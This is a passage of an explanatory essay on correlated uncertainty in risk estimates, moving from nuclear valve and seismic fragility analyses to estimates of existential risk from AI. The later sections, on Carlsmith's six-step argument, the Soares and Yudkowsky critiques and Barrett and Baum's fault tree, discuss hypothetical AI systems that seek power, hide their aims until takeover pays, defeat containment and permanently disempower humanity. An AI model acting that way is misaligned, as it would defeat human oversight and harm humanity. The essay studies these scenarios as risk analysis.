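The standard correction gives two valves of one type exactly the same failure rate. But the valves can differ in manufacture, wear and maintenance, so their true rates may not be equal. Wilson and Hunt (2000), who worked at the Idaho laboratory that develops SAPHIRE, argued in *Problems with correlated data* that sampling the rates separately would give more realistic answers.

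Wilson and Hunt call failure data "correlated" when two components take their failure rates from the same distribution. They thought many analysts misunderstood the term. They also argued that even when analysts used it as intended, the standard theory overestimated how often a group of components would fail. Giving each component a separate rate would also overestimate this, they argued, but by less. EPRI's 2008 guide and the NRC's later guidance still kept the correction for correlation.

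### What the distribution describes

The problem with Wilson and Hunt's definition is that two quantities can have the same distribution and still be related in many different ways. Suppose someone guesses the heights of two strangers, using the same distribution for both. Learning that one stranger is tall does not change the guess for the other. But if the two strangers turn out to be the same person, the heights must be equal, even though the distribution for each is unchanged.

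Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, gives a test for telling real variation from ignorance. A quantity that really varies would give different values if we could measure it repeatedly, while one that is fixed but unknown would give the same value every time.

For valves, the right sampling method depends on how much the true failure rate varies among valves of the same type. If they all have the same rate, one draw per trial is right for all of them. If their rates vary as widely as the distribution, each valve needs its own draw, and Wilson and Hunt's advice is correct.

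Their further claim, that sampling separate rates still gives a slightly high result, can also be true if the analyst has a list of the valves' individual failure rates, which analysts do not have in practice. Suppose a plant has 20 valves and the analyst knows all 20 rates but not which valve has which. If one position has a bad valve, fewer bad valves are left for the other, so the correlation is slightly negative, at −1/19. With the 1981 figures, the mean probability that both valves in a pair fail would be about 2.05 in a million, while separate sampling would give 2.25 in a million.

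In practice, failure rate distributions usually combine variation between components with ignorance about their rates. *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses* (1984) describes how several PRAs took the Reactor Safety Study's curves for variation across a population of components and widened them to allow for bias in the experts' estimates. If the experts were too optimistic about a type of valve, that error applies to every valve of the type, so the added uncertainty calls for a shared draw.

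Some researchers would avoid the choice by assigning only a range to a fixed but unknown quantity, with no probabilities inside it. If a valve's failure probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the probability that two such valves both fail is between 1 and 100 in a million, whether or not they share a rate. However, a range has no mean to compare with the NRC's limits, and Guarro doubts that a method combining ranges with probabilities could handle the large models now in use.

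### A correction between none and full

Let m be the mean failure probability of each valve, v its variance, and r the correlation between the two valves' failure probabilities. By the definition of correlation, the mean probability that both fail is

E(X_A X_B) = m² + r v.

This holds for any shape of distribution. Setting r to 1 gives the fully correlated result derived earlier, and setting it to 0 gives the result for separate rates. With m = 1.5 × 10⁻³ and v = 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is the 1981 variance after rounding, the formula gives:

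| r | Mean probability that both fail | Ratio to separate rates | Chance that B fails if A has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 4.15 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 | 2.8 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 6.05 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 | 4.0 in 1,000 |

The analyst can model each valve's failure probability as an average for the type plus an independent deviation. Both valves share the average, and the analyst is uncertain of its value. The variance v is then the sum of a shared part, from the average, and an individual part, from the deviation. Since r is the shared part divided by v, the shared part equals r v, and the analyst needs to add only this to m².

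More data reduce r because they reduce uncertainty about the average but not the real differences between valves. Suppose the two parts of the variance start out equal, at 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ each, so that r is 0.5. If new records cut the shared part to a tenth, r drops to about 0.09 and the mean for the pair to 2.44 in a million. That is only 8% more than separate sampling gives, so following Wilson and Hunt's advice would do little harm here, though it would do much more for a component with a sparse record.

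SAPHIRE's correlation classes do not allow partial correlation, since every member of a class gets the same value. For pairs, an analyst can work around this by running the model once with shared rates and once with separate rates, then interpolating between the two means, because the formula is linear in r.

Interpolation fails for three components. If the rates are lognormal and ρ is the correlation between their logarithms, the multiplier under partial correlation is the full multiplier raised to the power ρ. With an error factor of 10 and a ρ of 0.5, the multiplier falls from 7.1 to 2.7 for two components and from 360 to 19 for three. This ρ corresponds to a correlation between the rates themselves, r, of only 0.27, but interpolating with that r for three components would still give a multiplier of nearly 100. An analyst who enters a correlation in a program therefore has to know whether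 it applies to the rates or to their logarithms.

### Similar equipment in an earthquake

An earthquake shakes the whole plant at once, and similar equipment may share more than the shaking. Engineers call a component's probability of failure at a given level of shaking its fragility. They usually describe it with a lognormal distribution that has a median, the ground acceleration at which the component has an even chance of failing, and two measures of spread:

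- β_R is for random variation. Two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can load a tank differently, and nominally identical tanks can differ in strength.
- β_U is for uncertainty about the median itself.

β_R and β_U are both standard deviations of logarithms. Part of each may be common to two components, for example because they stand in the same building or because engineers calculated their strengths in the same way. The common part of β_U is state-of-knowledge correlation. It would disappear if the engineers learned the true medians, but the common part of β_R would remain.

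Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)*, which the NRC published as NUREG/CR-7237, include an example with two identical water tanks standing near each other. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026), in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis*, rework it step by step. Each tank has a median of 0.7 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, with a β_R of 0.20 and a β_U of 0.30. The analyst judges that 0.15 of each is common to the two tanks. Variances add but standard deviations do not, so the independent part of β_U is

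√(0.30² − 0.15²) = 0.26,

and the independent part of β_R is 0.13. The correlation between the logarithms of the two strengths is the common variance divided by the total:

ρ = (0.15² + 0.15²) / (0.20² + 0.30²) = 0.35.

A common standard deviation of 0.15 out of a total of 0.30 accounts for only a quarter of the variance, which is low for tanks whose capacities Korlapati and colleagues describe as highly dependent.

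These inputs give the following probabilities, averaged over the uncertainty about the medians:

| Ground acceleration | One tank fails | Both fail, independent strengths | Both fail, ρ = 0.35 | Both fail, identical strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 g | 10% | 1% | 2.4% | 10% |
| 0.70 g | 50% | 25% | 31% | 50% |
| 1.11 g | 90% | 81% | 82% | 90% |

The analyst has to set the level of shaking before multiplying the tanks' failure probabilities. If an earthquake were equally likely to produce 0.44 g or 1.11 g, each tank would fail half the time, and multiplying those averages would give a 25% chance that both fail. The correct figure is 41% even if the tanks' strengths are independent, because both tanks are likely to fail in the stronger earthquake. Seismic PRAs avoid this error by calculating the failure probability at each level of shaking and then averaging over how often each level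 occurs. How much the tanks have in common at a given level remains an open question.

### The all-or-nothing rule

Most seismic PRAs use the rule of thumb that identical components next to each other all fail together and all other components fail independently.

Budnitz and colleagues trace the rule to a research programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The programme's model included a full set of correlations between component responses, but calculating the risk required a Cray supercomputer and a lot of data. Michael Bohn then derived simpler rules from the results and, after discussion with other practitioners, reduced them to the present two cases. Engineers recognized early on that the first half of the rule was too cautious and the second could be too optimistic, but they generally assumed that the differences would not matter much.

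Budnitz and colleagues concluded that the choice of rule can matter. In many seismic PRAs a single failure dominates the core damage frequency, so the choice has little effect on that frequency, but it has more effect on conclusions about which equipment matters. The experts they consulted thought the choice made the most difference when each component's chance of failure is between about 5% and 25% or 35%, although they did not regard those limits as firm. With the two tanks, for example, a double failure at 0.44 g is ten times as likely if their strengths are identical as if they are independent, but at 1.11 g the two probabilities are close because both tanks will probably fail anyway.

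They also named the equipment for which the treatment of correlation was most likely to change results:

- masonry walls
- motor control centres
- large water tanks
- small fuel tanks for diesel generators
- heat exchangers
- service water and auxiliary feedwater pumps
- batteries and their racks

In one example from Budnitz and colleagues, four identical service water pumps sit side by side, and any one of them is enough to keep the plant safe. The usual rule treats the four pumps as one, so the three spares don't lower the calculated risk. Budnitz and colleagues thought it unlikely that all four would fail at exactly the same level of shaking.

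They recommended the method used for the tanks, which separates the common and independent parts of each uncertainty. John Reed, Martin McCann and others had proposed it in 1985. The table gives the results for sets of three components, as mean failures per million years.

| Three components | Independent | Partly shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, side by side, all fail | 1.02 | 1.15 | 4.16 |
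| Identical, on different floors, all fail | 0.61 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Different, side by side, all fail | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Different, on different floors, all fail | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| At least one fails | 7.79 | 6.49 | 4.34 |

For identical components side by side, the usual rule gives 4.16, 3.6 times the result with partial sharing. For different components side by side, it gives 0.36, a third too low. The rule therefore errs in both directions, as its critics had suspected. In the first row, assuming independence, as Wilson and Hunt prefer, gives a much closer result than assuming full correlation.

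The details are less reliable. Partial sharing raises the frequency by only 13% for identical components side by side but by 49% for different ones, although identical components should have more in common. In the fourth row, partial sharing gives a lower frequency than independence, which positive correlation cannot do. Budnitz and colleagues attribute this to the numerical integration, but the discrepancy is about 6%, not much smaller than the 8% effect in the second row.

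A limitation of the original method may explain part of the pattern. Soga, Higo and Miura (2022) show in *Theoretical comparison of models for a seismically induced joint failure probability* that the method lets components share uncertainty only in pairs. With three identical components, each must divide its variance between two partners, so no pair can have a correlation above 0.5. With 18, the maximum is 1/17. If the calculation for the first row used only pairs, it could not have represented three components that are almost perfectly alike. However, Budnitz and colleagues describe an extension to larger groups.

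Soga and colleagues recommend returning to the Livermore model. It has separate correlations for how components respond to the shaking and for how much they can withstand, and it sets no upper limit on either. The calculation once needed a supercomputer, but there are now efficient algorithms for it, and a standard Python library includes a function that does it.

### Recent results for partial correlation

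Nakajima, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancement of Seismic Fragility Evaluation of Equipment Considering Correlation and Impact Analyses*, studied the 18 steam relief valves in a model of a Japanese boiling water reactor. Failure of these valves dominated the plant's seismic core damage frequency, although one working valve is enough to control the pressure. The existing analysis gave all 18 the fragility of the weakest valve and assumed they failed together.

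Nakajima and colleagues divided the valves into two groups and varied the correlation between the groups. At a correlation of 0.8, the fragility curve was about midway between the curves for full dependence and independence. At 0.4, it was close to the curve for independence. Two components behave similarly. If each has a 10% chance of failing, both fail 1% of the time with independent strengths and 10% with identical ones. A correlation of 0.4 between the logarithms of their strengths gives 2.7%, and 0.8 gives 5.6%, still well below the 10% for identical strengths.

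In *A Bare-Bones Nuclear Power Plant Case Study to Test Uncertainty Propagation*, Gerontati, Karaferis and colleagues simulated a simplified plant with two identical cooling paths, either of which could cool the core. They compared correlations of zero, 50% and 100% between matching components, using 105 recorded ground motions scaled to different strengths. Loss of cooling became more likely as the correlation rose, though they thought the increase might look insignificant to engineers who work on ordinary buildings.

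They applied their 50% to the failures themselves, so it is not comparable with a correlation of 0.5 in the relief valve study, which is between strengths. If two components each fail 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 between their failures means that both fail 5.5% of the time. With the same correlation between the logarithms of their strengths, both fail only 3.2% of the time.

### Evidence that would fix the correlation

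To estimate r from ordinary failures, an analyst would have to follow individual valves for a long time and combine pairs from many plants. A valve that fails 1.5 times in 1,000 demands and is tested four times a year fails about once in 170 years, so the analyst can almost never tell from its record whether it is better or worse than its neighbour.

Suppose the industry recorded 100 cases in which one valve of a pair failed, and then followed the other valve through its next 40 tests, which would take ten years. With the 1981 figures, the analyst would expect about 6 failures among the second valves if r is 0, 11 if it is 0.5 and 16 if it is 1. These counts would vary by about three or four by chance alone, so the analyst could probably distinguish an r of 0 from an r of 1, but not 0.5 from either.

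The records would also be hard to interpret. After one valve fails, a plant may inspect or modify the other, which changes the rate the analyst wants to measure. A maintenance mistake could make both valves fail, and the analyst could confuse this common cause with a shared underlying rate. Comparing valves also cannot reveal an error that affects all of them, such as failures that plants across the industry did not report. The analyst has to judge the size of that shared error separately.

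For earthquakes, the ideal evidence would come from shaking several identical components together until they failed, and repeating this many times. Budnitz and colleagues had hoped to use existing data but found them inadequate. Records from real earthquakes contain few cases of the strong shaking that matters most, and those few are hard to interpret. Manufacturers and plants have tested a lot of equipment on shaking tables, but many tests stopped before anything failed and often involved only one item. Nakajima and colleagues also found it hard to set the correlation from theory or physical evidence, so they tried a range of values.

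Someone must therefore judge how dependent the components are. Budnitz and colleagues assign this to the engineer who calculates the fragilities, because that person has read the design documents and walked through the plant. They suggest running the PRA with the usual rule first, then treating neighbouring identical components as independent, and doing the detailed analysis only where the results change. They do not think their method can distinguish 90% dependence from 100%.

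The same approach works for the two valves. If the decision would be the same whether the probability is 2.25 or 6.05 in a million, the analyst does not need to know r. These limits are close enough to be useful because the analyst has assumed that the valves are physically independent and that r lies between 0 and 1. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) works through a fault tree for a pressure tank with independent, mixed and completely unknown dependence between the failures. For the two valves, unknown dependence would allow any probability from zero to 1.5 in 1,000, which is too wide a range to help.

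If the decision changes between the two limits, an analyst might choose full correlation to be safe. That is cautious for redundant equipment, but not where any single failure is enough to fail the system, as the last row of the three-component table shows. Korlapati and colleagues found this in a real plant's PRA. Two motor control centres on different floors formed one group. Under full correlation, the group had the median capacity of the weaker one, 1.22 g, but allowing for partial correlation lowered it to 1.13 g. For the supports of a steam generator, where two parts had almost equal strength, the median fell from 1.35 g to 1.23 g.

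## A six-step estimate of existential risk from AI

Forecasters of AI risk also multiply uncertain probabilities, one for each step in an argument. Several of these probabilities can depend on one judgment, even though they don't share a database entry as the failure rates of identical valves do. A forecaster who overlooks this dependence can get the overall probability wrong in the same way as an analyst who samples each valve's failure rate separately.

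In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically and permanently reduces how good humanity's future could be. Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

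| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
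| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six steps. He called the figures unstable. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The total was about 1% when he set every step to a low value and about 40% when he set every step to a high one.

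In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. The note gives only the new total. Raising step 5 from 40% to 80% would put the total above 10%, as would raising steps 3, 4 and 5 to 50%, 82% and 50%.

### When a product needs no correction

The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. For three events,

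P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This is true no matter how strongly the events depend on one another, as it was in the 1981 two-valve example. If Carlsmith's six numbers are the conditional probabilities he intended, their product needs no correction.

This error occurs if a forecaster judges a later step without considering what the earlier steps would have revealed, or if someone collects an average for each step separately and multiplies the averages as though they were unrelated.

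Suppose steps 3, 4 and 5 all depend on how hard it is to align AI systems, or give them the aims their developers intend. Suppose also that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that the steps are independent within each case. The averages over the two cases match Carlsmith's figures, but the model is not his.

| Step | If alignment is hard | If it is easy | Average | Correct figure given the earlier steps |
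|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 90% | 40% | 65% | 84% |
| 5 | 70% | 10% | 40% | 66% |
| All three | 44.1% | 0.4% | 22.3% | 22.3% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 10.4%, less than half the correct 22.3%. Multiplying each result by Carlsmith's figures for steps 1, 2 and 6 gives a total of 5.1% using the averages, compared with the correct 11.0%.

The last column shows the effect of updating on earlier steps, which the averages omit. Step 3 is seven times as likely if alignment is hard, so the probability of the hard case rises from 50% to 87.5% once step 3 has happened, and to 94% after step 4. A forecaster who updated in this way would give 40%, 84% and 66% for the three steps, and could correctly multiply them.

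Carlsmith's 65% and 40% may already include the updating, so it doesn't follow that his total should be 11%. Suppose the three steps have probabilities of 70%, 70% and 42% if alignment is hard, and 10%, 30% and 7% if it is easy. The correct conditional figures are then 40%, 65% and 40%, as he gave them, and the total is 5.1%. The steps are still strongly dependent, and a careless forecaster who used their averages of 40%, 50% and 24.5% would have reported 2.4%.

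So readers can't tell from the six published numbers whether the forecaster allowed for the dependence. A nuclear analyst can open the model file and check whether two pumps share a correlation class, but nobody can check a forecaster's judgment that way. Doubling the total as a precaution would count the dependence twice if the forecaster had already allowed for it.

The possible error is limited. If 40%, 65% and 40% were plain averages and nothing were known about the dependence between the steps, the probability of all three could be anywhere from zero to 40%, and the six-step total anywhere from zero to about 20%.

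Carlsmith acknowledged that his method could be biased because people may fail to imagine updating on the earlier steps, and so treat the steps as less correlated than they are. He also tried sampling each step's probability from a range. This narrowed the spread of totals, as separate draws do for valves, but he noted that it missed some correlations.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, thinks people should not make estimates of this kind at all. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, he describes how people can make almost anything look unlikely by listing the stages it has to pass through, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities.

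Yudkowsky's example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1.6%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

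Yudkowsky finds three faults in such forecasts:

- People multiply probabilities that are not properly conditional on the earlier stages.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages pushes the total towards zero.

Only the first involves dependence. A shared assumption could easily have produced the gap in Silver's case. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. His average chance at each stage is 50%, as in Silver's list. But his chance of passing all six is 27%, and after four successes his chance of passing the last two is 81%, because a weak candidate would almost never have passed the first four.

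A forecaster who knows the rule may still update too little. Yudkowsky suspects that people update much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. An analyst can update on a report that valve A has failed, but a forecaster working through the six steps has to imagine each outcome.

One election is weak evidence for a general fallacy, and Yudkowsky picked it after the fact. Trump's strong showing does not refute a 2% forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The comparison between 25% and 74% is better evidence because both figures describe the same remaining stages, though Silver may well have changed his figures by then.

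Yudkowsky also cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. He called it an egregious example. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes to success because one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy.

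A commenter on the exchange still doubted that Kaufman could have conditioned properly. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing and storing someone would go well. If it did go well, one likely reason would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would change most of his later probabilities, usually making success more likely. With about 30 steps, few people could do all that updating in their heads.

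### Soares's objection and Carlsmith's defence

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, applied the argument to the six-step estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He points out that a forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each of *n* steps about 50%, so the total drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method.

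Carlsmith had also published a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, slightly below the six-step total. The drift Soares describes would have made the three-step figure higher. This is weaker evidence against the drift than it looks, because Carlsmith was trying to keep his versions consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps.

Soares also tested himself, and his quick figures came to 77% with three steps and 69% with six. He took the difference as a sign that he too had updated too little. The difference is in the direction he predicted, but it is much smaller than the gap between either figure and 5%.

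Most of that gap comes from ordinary disagreement about AI. Soares gave step 3 a probability of 90% and step 5 95%, while Carlsmith gave each 40%. With averages like Carlsmith's, no treatment of the dependence could give more than about 20%, the limit calculated earlier, let alone 77%. Soares said the difference was stark enough to imply substantial disagreement about the subject itself.

He also argued that if one or two surprising stages on a forecaster's list have already happened, some underlying force probably connects the stages, so the forecaster should consider the later ones much more likely than before.

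Carlsmith agreed, but did not accept that this counts against listing steps. He argued that some claims require many things to happen, such as the prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He added in the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how much it requires.

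His remedy was to make any factor that drives several steps a separate step. In the alignment illustration, the forecaster first estimates how likely it is that alignment is hard, then multiplies 70%, 90% and 70% within the hard case. The hard case contributes 10.9% to the total and the easy case contributes 0.1%. The forecaster has to include both cases because a catastrophe can happen even if alignment is easy. For estimates made by judgment, this method serves the same purpose as drawing one failure rate per trial and using it for both pumps.

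Carlsmith suggested that the shared driver could be a very fast or concentrated advance in AI, or general incompetence in society's response. But he saw no reason to expect a real-world link between how hard alignment is and when advanced AI arrives or how well people respond to it. He thought a likelier link was "epistemically-flavored", for example that Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general. If one person's picture of the problem turns out to be accurate, all the steps in it become more likely together, which is a state-of-knowledge correlation in the strict sense.

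The date of arrival also affects how Carlsmith's 2021 figures can be updated. A reader who now regards step 1 as certain can divide the total by step 1's probability and get 7.9%, but only if the figures for the later steps still apply. When Carlsmith asked how the risk would change if human-level AI arrived after 2070, Soares said the odds would be much better. Someone who agrees should think step 3 is more likely if AI arrives early than if it arrives late, so they can't update step 1 without reconsidering the later steps.

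Soares also objected to the direction of the argument. Carlsmith lists what has to happen for a catastrophe, so any reluctance to give high probabilities lowers the risk estimate. One could instead list what has to happen for humanity to survive. Soares's example requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that asking how to avoid a catastrophe, instead of how to reach a safe state, may bias readers towards low estimates.

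Carlsmith replied that the survival version depends on whether all three conditions are necessary, and he thought they clearly were not. For instance, people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

The bias can run the other way in forecasts that list alternative routes to an outcome, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* argues. Suppose someone names ten routes to catastrophe and gives each 10%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. If all ten depend completely on one assumption with a 10% chance of being true, that chance is 10%. The same logic applies to two valves in series that both have to open, but with probabilities this large the error is more than sixfold instead of negligible.

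### Multiplying the superforecasters' medians

In 2022 and 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to review Carlsmith's argument and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023).

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
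|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4 | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6 | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Direct estimate of the total | – | – | 1% |

When the superforecasters estimated the total directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the steps. The gap could reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, but it could also arise when every forecaster is consistent, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three people judge two steps. One gives 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the last gives 10% for both. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the three people's totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%.

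A general tendency to optimism or pessimism would not explain the gap by itself either. If the same people were the pessimists at every step, the median forecaster would be the same person throughout, and that person's total would equal the product of the medians. Finding the fallacy requires comparing each forecaster's direct estimate with the product of that forecaster's own six numbers. The survey asked everyone whether the two differed significantly, and in which direction.

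Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He saw even less reason to defer to them on step 6, which he regarded as largely a question of ethics.

### Shuffling the answers to a survey

In 2022, a health economist went further by sampling a probability for each step, in an entry to the Future Fund's essay contest on AI risk. The fund, a grantmaker, put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% if advanced AI arrived. The economist's headline figure was 1.6%.

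The data came from 42 readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and two related sites, LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten. Fourteen described themselves as experts to some degree. The respondents answered a version of Carlsmith's questions that assumed advanced AI would arrive. It asked separately whether someone would deliberately set an AI to destroy humanity, because the contest was about systems out of anyone's control.

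To simulate one possible world, the economist picked a new random respondent for each of the six questions, took that person's answer, and multiplied the six answers together. Just over half of the 5,000 simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to estimate how likely it is that other civilizations exist.

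This shuffling is equivalent to drawing a separate rate for each pump. A respondent who thinks alignment is hopeless may well be pessimistic about the later steps too, but shuffling removes that correlation. One commenter on the essay imagined one forecaster who gives every step 10% and another who gives every step 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If their answers are shuffled, the mean drops to 2.6%, because 63 of the 64 possible combinations include at least one 10% answer, which puts their total below 10%. Shuffling therefore adds many low-risk combinations that neither forecaster believes in.

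Another commenter proposed a direct test, which was to multiply each respondent's own six answers and compare the results with the shuffled ones. The economist ran it:

| How the answers were combined | Mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers shuffled between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Keeping the answers together instead of shuffling them makes the mean 1.8 times as high. The economist accepted that shuffling might have lowered the result by about half, but thought this was tolerable when the uncertainty spanned a factor of ten or more. The essay already included a warning that the method was very sensitive to correlation between the steps.

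The economist also argued that the correlations in the survey were modest and mostly involved the alignment question, but the pattern of very low answers suggests otherwise. Three of the 42 respondents each gave at least three of the 19 answers below 10%. If the low answers had been scattered at random, the expected number of such respondents would have been about 0.3.

The correlation is harder to interpret. As a commenter pointed out, it could reflect the structure of the problem, in which case the calculation should preserve it, or it could come from errors of reasoning, in which case it is better removed by shuffling the answers. Keeping each respondent's answers together makes sense if respondents differ because they have different theories of how AI will develop, but the case for doing so is weaker if some people just give low numbers to everything. Either way, the factor of 1.8 measures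 how opinions correlate and is only indirect evidence about how the steps do.

The 1.6% is low mainly because it is a geometric mean of odds, rather than because of the shuffling. This average is found by converting each probability to odds, averaging the logarithms and converting back, which gives very low estimates a lot of influence. Several commenters objected that it is the wrong average for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. One commenter read the results as showing that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone would contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, so it could not be 1.6%.

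A simpler case shows the same thing. Suppose you win a bet if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so overall it is 25%, but taking the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 9%.

The essay compared the 1.6% with a total of 18.7% for a forecaster who ignores uncertainty. The comparison is inconsistent because the 18.7% comes from taking the geometric mean of the odds for each step and then multiplying, while the 1.6% comes from multiplying first. With ordinary means, the difference disappears. A commenter predicted that the mean of the shuffled results would approach the product of the mean answers, and the economist confirmed this with a product of 9.7% and a simulated mean of 9.65%. The two also agree for pumps whose failure rates are sampled separately.

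The economist did not insist on the geometric mean and said the spread of results mattered more. If either a competent electrician or a dangerous one wired your house, it is better to find out which before deciding what to do than to prepare for an average risk of fire. That is good advice, but the spread also depends on the shuffling and on a few extreme respondents. When the economist dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

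### When a shared assumption lowers the total

For two identical valves, the correction can only raise the mean. Two different steps, with uncertain probabilities X and Y, follow a more general rule:

E(XY) = E(X) × E(Y) + Cov(X, Y).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A shared assumption that makes one step more likely and another less likely therefore lowers the total.

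Steps 4 and 5 could be related in this way. Carlsmith expected that serious failures of AI systems would often lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. He also described the opposite danger, that systems might behave well long after people start using them because seizing power openly is not yet worth the risk.

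Suppose misaligned systems are equally likely to fail openly or to hide their aims. If they fail openly, damage of $1 trillion is very likely, at 90%, but people respond and the chance that it grows into a permanent loss of power is 10%. If they hide, the damage is less likely, at 40%, but by the time it comes the chance of losing power is 70%. The averages are again 65% and 40%. The probability that both steps happen is

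½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 18.5%,

compared with 26% from multiplying the averages. With Carlsmith's figures for the other four steps, the total is 3.7% instead of 5.1%. Here an episode of massive damage is reassuring evidence about step 5, because it suggests that the systems are of the kind that fail openly. A forecaster who had taken this in would lower step 5 from 40% to 28%.

Now suppose the shared assumption is how capable the first dangerous systems are. Very capable systems have a 90% chance of doing the damage and a 70% chance of then taking power, while weaker ones have chances of 40% and 10%. These are the same four numbers in different pairs, with the same averages, but the total is 6.6% and the correct figure for step 5 is 52%.

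Knowing that two steps share an assumption is therefore not enough to show whether the total should rise or fall. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about steps 4 and 5. Soares thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a world that reached step 4 would usually reach step 5. He also doubted that people would learn from a warning, since a pandemic that cost $10 trillion had not, in his view, led to serious precautions against the next one. Carlsmith found the pandemic comparison fairly compelling, but still expected that an AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would lead to research bans and intense international coordination. He was more sympathetic to the claim that the two steps are closely correlated, and said he had been thinking of revising step 5 to reflect this.

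## AI misuse models and layered safeguards that share an assumption

Carlsmith based his estimate on his own judgment of six steps. Other researchers have modelled AI risk with the fault trees and simulations that nuclear analysts use. These models are more explicit, so readers can check which uncertainties the calculation treats as shared.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew an early fault tree of this kind. The top event is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects, that developed by repeatedly improving itself. Six conditions must all hold:

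- An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People build an AI that does so.
- Containment fails.
- People's attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

At this level, the tree has a single cut set of six events. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought many of the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Anyone who adds probabilities would have to consider dependence between the events. For example, a more capable AI would probably be harder both to contain and to deter, so multiplying the average probabilities of those two conditions would underestimate their joint probability.

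### From benchmark scores to attack probabilities

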